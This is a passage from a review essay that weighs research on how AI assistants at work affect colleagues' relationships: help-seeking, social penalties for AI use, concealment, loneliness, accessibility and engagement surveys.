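The participants may not have noticed. They answered 35 questions about teamwork, such as how well they had communicated and supported each other, and none of the 25 combinations had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Ju and Aral think that modest effects probably exist but that their sample was too small to detect them. Still, if people can't easily tell which assistant they work best with, those who choose a personality from a menu, as OpenAI lets them do, may pick one they like instead of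 one that helps them.

Ju and Aral found that some personality pairings do worse than others, though they conclude more broadly that pairing improves collaboration. They did not compare an assistant chosen to match its user with an ordinary one, which is the comparison an employer would need before paying for matching. The differences in personality were also small. On the researchers' own measures of language, agents high and low on a trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. More distinct personalities might have had larger effects, including on how people felt.

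### Workers whom the default design suits badly

A tool can do well on average and still work badly for a small group. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of software developers in which 1.7% had a visual impairment. At that rate, the promotion experiment would have included about a dozen visually impaired people, and all of them could have found the assistant unusable without much changing the result.

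Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Many used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. A sighted programmer can glance at a suggestion and carry on, but someone using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, hears a beep and then the suggestion over everything else. One participant called the default settings "really, really, chatty" and not sensible for blind users at all.

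ChatGPT had different problems. It lacked headings and button labels, so people had to listen to their own question again before they reached the answer. Updates sometimes broke things that had worked. Participants coped by switching features off, using web versions that answered only when asked, or writing their own programs to avoid the interface. One participant who had a bad first experience never went back to see whether the makers had fixed the problems.

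Even so, all the participants had used generative AI and most used it daily. One described spending a whole day checking 1,000 lines of code character by character for a missing bracket that ChatGPT could now point out. The assistants fitted the task very well but the person rather badly, and people put up with the poor personal fit because the tools helped with their work, so a survey of how often they used AI would have missed the problem.

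Unlike the insurance analyst, many of these professionals were glad to stop asking colleagues questions. They had been uncomfortable asking sighted colleagues for help because they feared seeming dependent or taking up too much time. One called AI "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". AI descriptions of diagrams and screen layouts also let some of them join conversations they couldn't join before. People may ask their colleagues for less help and feel more accepted, although Cha and colleagues did not measure belonging.

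Mistakes were a greater risk for blind users than for their sighted colleagues. If an assistant misdescribes a chart, a blind user may only be able to find out by asking a sighted person, which is what they were trying to avoid. One participant said they simply have to trust the answer to get the work done.

In a larger study, Sesari and colleagues found 199 developers whose public profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, mentioned a disability. They compared the developers' activity before and after Copilot became free to everyone in December 2024. In most groups, people submitted changes less often but modified more code, and the researchers found no evidence that the change differed between disabilities. They could not see who used Copilot, and they did not compare these developers with non-disabled ones. The results can't show whether the tool serves disabled developers worse or whether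 anyone found it maddening to use.

Default designs can suit some groups well. The *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* found high satisfaction when the UK's Department for Business and Trade tried out Microsoft's Copilot for office work in late 2024, particularly among people with specialised needs. Çelebi (2025), in *UK study finds Microsoft 365 Copilot especially valuable for neurodiverse employees*, reports that 72% of users were satisfied overall and that neurodiverse staff, such as people with autism or dyslexia, were significantly more satisfied. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, so staff who expected the tool to help them were probably overrepresented.

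A satisfied user may also have done a lot of work to make the tool fit. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes a study of 61 Reddit groups. It found that an assistant's default answers often assumed a typical reader, so neurodivergent people wrote their condition and preferences into its standing instructions. Sesari and colleagues cite another study in which neurodivergent people used AI to hide their traits and write the way others expected. This may help them be accepted, but it requires the worker to adapt.

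Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, tested a state-of-the-art open-source speech recognition system on 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. The most common error was a wrong word in place of the right one, and most of these substitutions changed the meaning. The sample is small and all male, but an error rate that high would make the minutes of a meeting unreliable.

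Users may give up on a tool that works poorly for them. In tests reported in *StepWrite* (2025), people complained that dictation tools misheard their accents, and several non-native speakers stopped using the voice commands in Microsoft Word even though they had a printed list of them.

Colleagues can also think less of a speaker because of the software's mistakes. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that audiences rated both speakers and their content lower when the subtitles contained errors. Ratings fell equally for speakers with standard and non-standard American accents. But earlier research found that automatic subtitles contain more errors for people with non-standard accents, so they would be rated lower more often. A presenter facing the audience may never see the errors.

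## Scenario experiments: how AI use changes relations with colleagues

An AI assistant can affect how people get on with their colleagues even when it suits its user and makes no mistakes. People who use one may ask their colleagues for less help, and those colleagues may think less of work done with AI. Researchers have studied both possibilities mainly in scenario experiments.

### Why asking for help matters

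A person who asks a colleague for help often also learns what he knows, shows that she values his judgment, and makes it easier for him to come to her next time. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research linking such requests to trust, creativity and better job performance. The insurance analyst only wanted to know why a number looked odd, but her questions also maintained a working relationship.

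Asking for help also has drawbacks. The asker admits that she can't solve the problem alone and may look less competent, especially to a boss. She takes up someone's time and may feel that she owes a favour. Psychologists call this the help-seeker's dilemma. An AI assistant avoids most of these drawbacks because the conversation is private and there is no favour to return, although owing a favour gives people a reason to speak again.

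### Asking a colleague after using AI

Chow and colleagues tested whether people who have used AI for a task still want a colleague's help with it. They recruited 248 US knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. Nearly all read ten short scenarios, two without AI and eight with it. In each, they were preparing part of a presentation due that day while a colleague worked on another part. Their responses produced 2,444 usable ratings.

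The four tasks were checking whether one's view of a past project was reasonable, brainstorming product ideas, improving a draft, and searching for competitors' products. The AI scenarios also varied in whether the assistant supported the person or did the task for them, whether it was a general chatbot or one that also drew on the company's files, and whether the person used it privately or in a workspace that the team could see.

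After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use Sam's feedback. The researchers call this help-seeking. To measure connection, they also asked whether participants would feel comfortable involving Sam and whether they would rather work without Sam. The table shows the differences in points. The connection figures for single tasks are calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

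| | Help-seeking | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of no AI, all tasks | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| AI instead of no AI, brainstorming | −0.41 | −0.39 |
| AI instead of no AI, improving a draft | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| AI instead of no AI, checking one's view | −0.17 (may be chance) | −0.23 |
| AI instead of no AI, searching | −0.12 (may be chance) | −0.18 |
| Private instead of visible AI use | −0.31 | −0.34 |
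| AI does the task instead of supporting | +0.04 (may be chance) | +0.03 (may be chance) |
| Company-specific instead of general AI | −0.03 (may be chance) | +0.01 (may be chance) |

A drop of 0.24 points is equivalent to about one person in four lowering their answer by a point. On every task, people still leaned towards asking for help. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but "need it less".

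Help-seeking fell most for brainstorming. Connection seemed to follow the same pattern, but those differences between tasks could be due to chance. One participant expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. Any single idea from AI may be better, but AI-assisted proposals and advertisements in the earlier experiments tended to resemble one another, so brainstorming may be the task for which a team most needs a colleague's different view.

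One weakness of the comparison is that people in the AI scenarios had already had help with the task, while people in most of the scenarios without AI had worked it out alone. Someone who had just asked a different colleague might also feel less need to ask Sam. Consistent with this, AI made the least difference to searching, the one task where people without AI had already consulted outside sources. A scenario in which another person helped first would show how much of the drop is specific to AI.

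The connection questions also cover only whether someone wants Sam involved in one task, which is narrower than their name suggests. A person can prefer to write a slide alone without feeling any less accepted by the team.

### Using AI where colleagues can see it

Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more than how much of the work the AI did. The AI scenarios were split about evenly between private and visible use, so the averages imply that private use lowered help-seeking by about 0.39 points compared with no AI, and visible use by about 0.09. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried to solve it.

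However, none of the scenarios without AI mentioned a shared workspace. People may find it easier to ask a colleague who can already see the problem, whether or not AI is involved. The workspace may therefore have encouraged people to ask for help in general, rather than countering an effect of AI. Chow and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace could shift work onto the helper, who may have to read a long exchange with a chatbot to find the question.

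The researchers also conclude that AI puts the relationships of individual contributors (employees who are not managers) at greater risk than those of managers. In the AI scenarios, junior contributors scored 0.50 points lower than managers on help-seeking and 0.40 lower on connection. For senior contributors, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.40. But only 21 participants were managers, and managers may be more willing to ask for help with or without AI. The gap in help-seeking was almost as large when the researchers included the scenarios without AI. To show that AI affects contributors more, they would need to show that contributors' ratings fell further than managers' when AI entered the scenario, and they don't report that comparison.

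### How people judge AI users

Some participants liked the shared workspace because they would not have to admit to using AI, and their worry was reasonable. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did see them that way. Others also judged AI users less favorably than people who had help from other sources, so getting help does not explain the penalty.

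In one of these experiments, people chose whom to hire for a task and had a financial incentive to choose well. The poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024) reports that those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. If only non-users act on the prejudice, it should fade as more people use AI.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated made-up advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants. However, these were patients judging doctors, and colleagues may be more forgiving.

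Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same code and varied only whether another engineer had supposedly written it with AI. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The size of the penalty also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), who found that people criticised others much less for using AI for code or schedules than for social tasks. With social tasks, people thought the AI user cared less as well as making less effort. An employee may therefore risk more by having AI write a thank-you note to a colleague than a spreadsheet formula.

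These judgments could also affect how colleagues behave. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people give less help to coworkers who work with AI because they see those coworkers as dependent on it. An employee who asks for less help may therefore also be offered less.

### Suspicion without proof

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, studied what happens when people merely suspect AI use. In three experiments with 334, 334 and 272 US adults, each participant read press releases attributed to four fictional freelancers. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Participants rated how likely each text was to be AI-written, how good the text was and how likely they would be to hire the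 freelancer.

The more strongly people suspected AI, the lower they rated the writing. Their stated likelihood of hiring the freelancer fell from about 75 out of 100 at the lowest level of suspicion to about 40 at the highest. The hiring was hypothetical. The researchers also did not assign suspicion at random, so readers may have suspected AI because they disliked a press release, rather than the other way around. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how much harm an accusation would do.

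People suspected men more often than women (42% against 35%). They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names and faces more often than white Americans (42% against 35%), but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for writing style. The researchers found no clear difference between Black and white freelancers. At a given level of suspicion, the groups received similar ratings and had similar chances of being hired.

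Every participant who thought that AI had written a press release was wrong. Some took grammatical mistakes as evidence of AI, while others took them as evidence of a human author. People who avoid AI can therefore still face the penalty. In her dissertation, Kadoma points out that some employers encourage AI at work but forbid it in job applications, and have no reliable way to enforce the ban. Detection software wrongly flags the writing of non-native English speakers more often than that of native speakers.

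### Why people might hide their AI use

People will tend to hide their AI use if admitting it loses them respect and hiding it does them no harm. Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested this with 647 people in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. Readers thought worse of a message's sender when they knew the sender had used AI. When nobody mentioned AI, they formed favourable impressions and seldom considered that the sender might have used it. Molnar told PsyPost in *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* that even heavy AI users were no more suspicious.

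More than a third of judgments in the freelancer experiments leaned towards AI, which seems to conflict with this finding, but those participants had to say whether AI had written each text. Most readers of an ordinary work email are never asked that, so someone who uses AI without saying so usually gets the credit for a well-written message.

People may also give up useful help to protect their image, as Almog (2026) found in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. The field experiment involved real pay, so its findings do not depend on what people say they would do. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

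Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to look for accuracy. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their good record did not help.

They mainly feared looking unsure of their own judgment. Almog let workers choose a strength for the company to mention in its public feedback on them. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used AI, the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled. Their fear had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked someone down slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

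Visibility seems to have opposite effects in the two studies, but Chow's participants imagined a friendly colleague, while Almog's workers faced someone who could affect their pay. An employer who sets up a shared AI workspace to bring people together may get Almog's result if managers can also read it. Some employees might move to a private chatbot, and interviewers have met workers who hide their AI use.

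Concealment also makes research harder. Almog cites Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey where little was at stake.

### Teammate or tool

Employers might try to make AI use more acceptable by describing the AI as a teammate. Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents this way, and researchers disagree about whether it is wise.

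The philosophers Nyholm and Smids argue that a robot can be a good colleague if it is supportive and works constructively with people. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reviews two studies that also support seeing AI as a teammate. In one, people felt better when they saw AI as a teammate than as a tool. In the other, work seemed more meaningful with AI as a teammate but less so with AI as a superior. People who think of AI as a partner may also question it and explain what they need, instead of accepting its first answer.

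In Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?*, Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, argues against calling AI a teammate. Her recent work suggests that the label may make people less willing to work with AI. They may worry about their jobs or feel that their employer values them less if it gives software the same status. She adds that research has not shown any benefit from the label. In an earlier experiment, her team found that people cared more about an AI partner's competence than its likeability, whereas they usually put likeability first with human partners.

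Calling AI a tool may also help preserve contact between colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study of designers who mostly saw AI as a tool and often checked its suggestions with other designers first.

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tried to test directly the effect of calling an AI a teammate rather than a tool. They randomly assigned 217 people to imagine working with an AI described in one of these two ways, then asked about the team's cohesion. The descriptions didn't change how participants saw the AI's role, so the experiment can't show how the label affects cohesion.

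The researchers then regrouped participants by how they saw the AI. Those who saw it as a teammate reported a more cohesive team, and the strength of this link depended on how much they trusted the AI. But the researchers had not assigned these views, so the link may arise because generally trusting people see both software and teams more favorably. Participants were also rating a team that included the AI, so their answers may not show how close they felt to human colleagues.

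In the failed test, a written description did not change how people saw an imaginary AI, so a new job title for a real one may not achieve much either. Employers can encourage people to question and brief an AI assistant without giving it the status of a colleague.

### Assistants that are too capable or too eager

A very capable AI assistant may leave its user with less to be proud of. Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 people videos of a team meeting in which a team leader dealt with colleagues and an AI. The AI was either more or less competent and either more or less proactive, and each participant saw all four versions. Some participants judged the situation from the point of view of the person working with the AI, and others from that of a coworker.

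Participants generally gave better ratings for ownership, meaningful work, satisfaction and people's roles in the team when the AI was less competent or less proactive. Some results depended on whether participants imagined working with the AI or watching. For example, a less proactive AI improved satisfaction more for those who imagined working with it.

The study split only 50 people between two viewpoints, so the details may well not hold up in a larger one. Participants also did not have to do the work that a weaker AI would have left them. In the experiment with professionals who had to copy AI text, people enjoyed the task more even though it felt less meaningful.

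The result on proactivity is still useful because developers can change how often an assistant interrupts without making it less capable. The result on competence is harder to apply because few employers would buy a less capable assistant to make their staff feel better.

### Intentions and conduct

Chow and colleagues cite evidence that answers to scenarios can approximate real decisions, but people who say they would ask Sam may not bother when a deadline is close. Others may ask more than they expect, because they run into Sam in the corridor.

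In the field experiment at the European technology firm, employees with an assistant gained contacts over three months, which seems to contradict Chow's result. Both findings could be right, because someone may ask for less help with each task and still gain contacts in other ways. Chow's scenarios could not capture this because they stopped at a single request. Some employees report in surveys that they ask colleagues less, but that does not show that they have less contact overall.

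Scenarios may exaggerate the penalties for using AI. Participants often know little about the imaginary engineer or doctor except whether that person used AI, so this fact strongly affects their judgment. People judging a colleague of five years can also consider that colleague's record of good and bad work. But knowing someone for a long time could also increase the penalty, if people discover that years of thoughtful messages came from a chatbot.

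In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), participants dealt with either an AI or a person, then rated a caption written by someone unconnected with the first task. Those who had dealt with the AI gave ratings about 0.24 standard deviations lower. The study measured actual behaviour, but only after a single encounter. An office worker may switch between AI and colleagues dozens of times a day, and the effect could either build up or fade as they stop noticing the difference.

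## Surveys and diary studies: loneliness, trust and engagement

Scenario experiments cover only one imagined request for help. To learn how people feel after weeks or years of working with AI, researchers mostly ask employees about their own jobs. Surveys reach far more workplaces than experiments, but they rarely show whether AI caused the feelings people report.

### Loneliness after working with AI

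Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, combined a survey with three experiments, involving a total of 794 people. They expected frequent work with AI to have two effects. People look for signs that others accept them, such as a smile during a chat, and they don't get these from AI. Employees who work with it all day may therefore want more human contact and help colleagues as a way of getting it. They may also feel lonely, and lonely people tend to sleep worse and drink more.

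The survey followed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company for three weeks in spring 2021. In the first week they reported how often they worked with AI, and in the second how lonely they felt and how much they wanted contact. In the third, a colleague rated how much each engineer helped others, and a relative at home reported on the engineer's sleep and drinking.

Two of the experiments took place in companies, one with Indonesian property consultants and one with Malaysian office staff in areas such as finance and marketing. For three working days, half of the participants used AI as much as possible and the other half didn't use it. In the third experiment, US workers gave online advice to an imaginary lemonade stand, with or without a talking AI adviser, and then said how they expected to behave later that day.

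The first two rows of results in the table show differences in rating points. For Taiwan, these are the differences associated with each extra point of AI use, and for the experiments, they are the differences between the AI group and the control group. The last three rows show whether people who used more AI differed overall, based on the correlations that Tang and colleagues published.

| | Taiwan (survey) | Indonesia (experiment) | US (online experiment) | Malaysia (experiment) |
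|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 166 | 120 | 214 | 294 |
| Wish for contact | +0.34 | +2.24 | +0.82 | +1.47 |
| Loneliness | +0.28 | +2.10 | +0.53 | +0.70 |
| Helping colleagues | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Insomnia | higher | higher | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Drinking | higher | higher | lower | no clear difference |

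Loneliness and the wish for contact were higher with AI in all four studies, but some of the experiments are less convincing than others. In Indonesia, consultants using AI scored about 4.9 for loneliness after three days, while those not using it scored about 2.8. Such a large gap after so short a time suggests that some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Before the US experiment started, the AI group already scored much lower than the other group on attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep one's distance from other people. The correlation between group and avoidance was −0.52, which random assignment of 214 people would almost never produce. People low in avoidance probably want more contact anyway, so this difference could explain part of the result. The Malaysian groups were well matched, and their results are the best evidence that AI use can make people lonelier.

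The evidence on how these feelings affect behavior and sleep is weaker. Tang and colleagues report that AI use made people want more contact, which led them to help others more, and made them lonelier, which led to more insomnia. They calculated each indirect effect by multiplying two estimates. For insomnia, these are the effect of AI use on loneliness and the association between loneliness and poor sleep. Only the first estimate comes from random assignment, so the second may partly reflect tired people feeling lonelier.

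Indirect effects can also cancel out, leaving no overall change. The published coefficients from Malaysia imply that the wish for contact raised helping by about 0.15 points, while loneliness lowered it by the same amount. They also imply that loneliness raised insomnia by about 0.27 points and the wish for contact reduced it by about 0.28. The employees using AI felt lonelier, but they helped colleagues and slept about as well as the control group did.

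They also reported having as much contact with colleagues as the control group, as did the Indonesian consultants. This fits the researchers' explanation that AI fails to meet a social expectation better than the simpler one that AI users see less of other people. Tang and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the two explanations. If theirs is right, staff could become lonelier even if their employer kept every meeting.

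### Why some people react more strongly

Tang and colleagues expected AI to most affect people with high attachment anxiety, who want close relationships but worry that others will leave them out or abandon them. In Malaysia, AI use raised loneliness by 1.12 points among people one standard deviation above the average in attachment anxiety. Among people one standard deviation below the average, the increase was 0.27 points, which could be due to chance.

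The other two experiments also found a larger effect on loneliness among anxious people, but the Taiwanese survey did not. Anxiety strengthened the wish for contact in all four studies, though less reliably in Taiwan. An average may therefore not show that a few employees find working with AI very lonely while many hardly notice a difference.

These results date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The property consultants' systems matched customers with homes and estimated prices, and the researchers assumed that AI responds to everyone in much the same way. Current assistants hold conversations and adapt to their users, which could make working with them less lonely, but they can also answer many more of the questions that people used to ask each other, which could have the opposite effect. More recent surveys measure trust, coordination and connection instead of helping, sleep and drinking,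 so they do not repeat the test.

### Going to AI before colleagues

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% of workers use AI in place of a teammate when they want to find something out quickly, and 37% do so for routine chats or check-ins. Only 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues, but 49% said their teammates now ask AI first and so come to them less.

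The last two figures can both be right. One person who stops asking questions may affect several colleagues, and people who only sometimes choose AI would not call it a habit. But workers cannot see most of their colleagues' conversations with AI, so someone who gets fewer questions may blame AI when the real reason is a reorganisation, or that colleagues have learned the answers.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*, half of employees in a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. The study covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Half is much higher than BetterUp's 20%, but someone who once asked a chatbot about a spreadsheet could count towards the KPMG figure and not BetterUp's.

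Workers who turned to AI more often also reported less trust and worse coordination in their teams. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes this as a drop of at least 20% once people start asking AI instead of a colleague. The survey does not show a drop, because it compared different workers and did not follow anyone before and after they started asking AI. People in badly coordinated teams may ask AI because their colleagues don't reply.

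BetterUp also found that 71% of daily AI users called their team highly specialised, compared with 56% of infrequent users. The researchers interpret this as a false impression from working with a tool that seems to know everything. The daily users could also be right, if specialised teams use AI more.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in these findings. In an infographic about an earlier survey, it presents its platform as the way to turn spending on AI into better performance. The answers may still be accurate, but the company has a reason to emphasise problems that coaching might solve.

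*AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026) reports a similar finding from the technology company Cisco. In January 2026, Cisco found that its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did. Cisco concluded that AI can isolate people when they adopt it individually instead of together. This is plausible, but employees who already trusted their teams less may have had more reason to use AI.

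People give mostly practical reasons for turning to AI instead of a colleague, and these don't necessarily mean that they dislike their colleagues. In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, cited by SmarterArticles, the most common reason was that AI is available at any hour (42%), followed by its speed and quality (30%) and a steady supply of ideas (28%).

### Mattering

Most of this research concerns people who use AI, but the colleagues they no longer turn to with questions may lose more. Zach Mercurio, a leadership researcher at Colorado State University, wrote about this in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, he describes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore." People asked Copilot instead, and the manager had begun to question his purpose.

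Mercurio uses "mattering" to mean feeling noticed, affirmed and needed. The idea goes back to the sociologist Morris Rosenberg, who in the 1970s studied whether teenagers felt they mattered to their parents. Mattering overlaps with belonging but differs from it, because a team may be fond of a colleague and invite him to lunch without needing anything he knows.

The insurance analyst's colleague in the claims department may be in this position. A study of AI users would include her experience but not his, even though she stopped visiting him because of her use of AI.

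The BetterUp survey's 49% is the closest available figure for whether people feel needed, but it only measures how often colleagues ask them questions. Some questions show respect for a person's expertise, while many are routine. An expert who no longer has to answer the routine ones may feel more valued if the difficult ones still reach her.

It can be hard to tell which questions are routine. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026) argues that a quick question sometimes reveals a fundamental misunderstanding between two people. The analyst's questions about odd-looking numbers were similar in that they also helped her office find mistakes.

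### Engagement and connection

If AI were making most workers feel less needed or connected, national surveys might show it. Gallup counts employees as engaged when they are involved in and enthusiastic about their work and workplace. In the third quarter of 2026, 29% of US employees were engaged, the lowest share since 2011, according to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026). The figure comes from an August survey that included 21,648 adults.

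The Gallup question closest to belonging is whether someone at work cares about the employee as a person. The share who strongly agreed was 47% in March 2020, 40% in the first half of 2026 and 37% in the third quarter. Harter (2026) concludes in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* that communication and support from managers are important when companies introduce AI.

That may be good advice, but the timing does not suggest that AI is the main cause of the decline. Engagement fell from 36% in 2020 to 31% in 2024, then stayed there until mid-2026 while AI use grew quickly. The latest drop was largest among fully remote workers, at five points, compared with two for hybrid workers and about one for people on site. Remote workers may find it easiest to replace colleagues with AI, but they also differ from other workers in many ways.

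Workers with more exposure to AI were more engaged. In Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*, which covers the first half of 2026, engagement was six points higher in organisations that had adopted AI than in those that had not. Within adopting organisations, it was eight points higher among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often. Engagement was 48% among employees whose manager actively supported the team's use of AI and 30% among the rest.

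Gallup acknowledges that the six-point gap may reflect the industries that adopt AI. It is less careful about the eight-point gap, where it calls AI use "more clearly the operating factor". Comparing people within adopting organisations removes some differences, but not the most obvious one, which is that enthusiastic employees are more likely to try a new tool. Managers who support AI may also be better managers in general.

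By the third quarter, the advantage for adopters had shrunk from five points to two among remote workers and from eight to two among hybrid workers, though it was still four to five points among people on site. The benefits of AI may be wearing off for people who work from home, or adopters may look more like everyone else as more ordinary companies adopt AI.

Engagement is also a poor substitute for belonging. An employee can be absorbed in her work and hardly know her colleagues. Similarly, people at Procter & Gamble enjoyed a day of working with AI, but there was no sign that they felt closer to anyone.

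A survey by ISS, a workplace and facility services company, asked about connection more directly. MacAndrew (2026), in *ISS study says AI makes workplace human contact vital*, reports that 10% of 19,004 workers in 18 countries said AI-related changes to their role made them feel less connected to their organisation, and that 22% thought being physically present was more important than ever. Both shares were higher among people aged 18 to 34, at 13% and 28%.

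ISS asked about the organisation rather than colleagues, and many people feel close to their team but indifferent to head office. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause. Even so, the great majority did not report the loss, so a general collapse in connection is unlikely. Like BetterUp, ISS has a commercial interest in what it emphasises, because it makes money from workplaces that people go to.

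### Using the time that AI saves

AI may also give people more time for each other. In a study described in *Harvard Business Review*, participants who used AI to eliminate drudgery had 15% lower burnout rates. They also reported more social connection with peers, because they spent more time away from the keyboard. Similarly, employees with an AI assistant gained contacts in the network experiment at the European technology firm.

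The two kinds of result are compatible if they depend on which tasks people give to AI. An analyst who has AI format her tables saves an hour and still needs the claims department to explain odd numbers. If she has AI explain the numbers instead, she saves the same hour but no longer has a reason to visit the department. Surveys that measure only how often people use AI would put both cases in the same group.

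People with more time also don't necessarily spend it with colleagues. Employers may respond to faster work by assigning more. Fortune (2025) reported that 88% of the most productive AI users in a survey felt burned out. Among the heaviest users, 64% said they had a better relationship with AI than with their human teammates. These people may have turned to AI because they already had heavy workloads.

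### AI as a rival, a collaborator or both

People's feelings about AI may depend on what they think it is doing in their profession. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people in the US who write for a living, including journalists, authors and technical writers. Participants rated separately, on seven-point scales, how far they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, so someone could agree with both.

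The researchers sorted participants into four groups, and the largest (146 people) saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator. Another 108 saw it mainly as a collaborator, 84 mainly as a rival, and 65 as neither. These numbers don't show how common each view is among writers, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and negative opinions. A statistical check slightly favoured three groups over four, but the researchers kept four to match their theory.

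Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction. Each extra point on the collaboration scale was associated with 0.16 points more productivity and 0.12 points more satisfaction. Seeing AI as a rival was not clearly linked to either, but it was linked to more effort to maintain skills, including social skills such as persuading colleagues and clients.

Both views were also associated with more "relational crafting", which means choosing to change one's working relationships. The link was stronger for rivalry (0.26 points) than for collaboration (0.15). Varanasi and colleagues had expected this because people who feel threatened by a technology tend to rely more on one another. However, their job-crafting questions also covered avoiding people one does not get along with, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a writer has become closer to anyone.

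The researchers conclude that it is best to see AI as both a collaborator and a rival, and suggest designing tools with more friction to encourage a sense of rivalry. Writers who held both views reported being highly productive and working hard on their skills. But they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator, and nothing shows that making a contented writer feel threatened would improve her work.

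The paper also describes long-term skill deterioration as a downside of collaborating with AI, but its results do not support this, and the study did not test the writers' skills. Writers who collaborated more with AI did not report putting less effort into maintaining their skills, and they reported slightly more effort on cognitive skills.

### Which came first

Except for those from Tang's experiments, nearly all these findings could also reflect reverse causation. Lonely people may turn to AI to have something to talk to, and overloaded people may use it because they have no time to wait for an answer. Measuring AI use first does not always rule this out. The Taiwanese engineers reported their AI use a week before their loneliness, but they were not asked how lonely they were at the start.

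Self-selection is a related problem, because people decide how much AI to use, and those who use it most may differ in personality, workload or type of job. Employers influence the choice too. The writers who saw AI as a collaborator were more likely to work where the rules encouraged its use, so some of their satisfaction may come from liking their employer's policy.

Another problem is shared-method bias, which arises when the same person answers every question in a questionnaire. Someone in a bad mood may give low marks to her team, job and software, making the three seem related. Other people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This tendency could help explain why writers who saw AI as a rival and writers who saw it as a collaborator both reported more of every kind of job crafting.

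Varanasi and colleagues checked for this bias and found that a single common factor explained only 18.2% of the variation in the answers. One habit of answering is therefore unlikely to have produced all the results, but it could still have strengthened some of them. Tang and colleagues had a better remedy in Taiwan and Indonesia. They asked participants' coworkers about helping and participants' relatives about sleep and drinking, though this meant that only people who lived with a relative could take part.

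A longitudinal study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would help with the first two problems. Researchers could ask employees every week about their loneliness and AI use and then estimate two equations:

loneliness this week = usual loneliness + a × loneliness last week + b × AI use last week

AI use this week = usual AI use + c × AI use last week + d × loneliness last week

The "usual" terms differ between people, so the equations compare people with themselves rather than with more sociable colleagues. If b is positive and d is close to zero, loneliness tends to follow AI use. If only d is positive, people tend to turn to AI after becoming lonely. If both are positive, loneliness and AI use may reinforce each other. Gallup's quarterly figures can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they compare national averages rather than changes in individuals.

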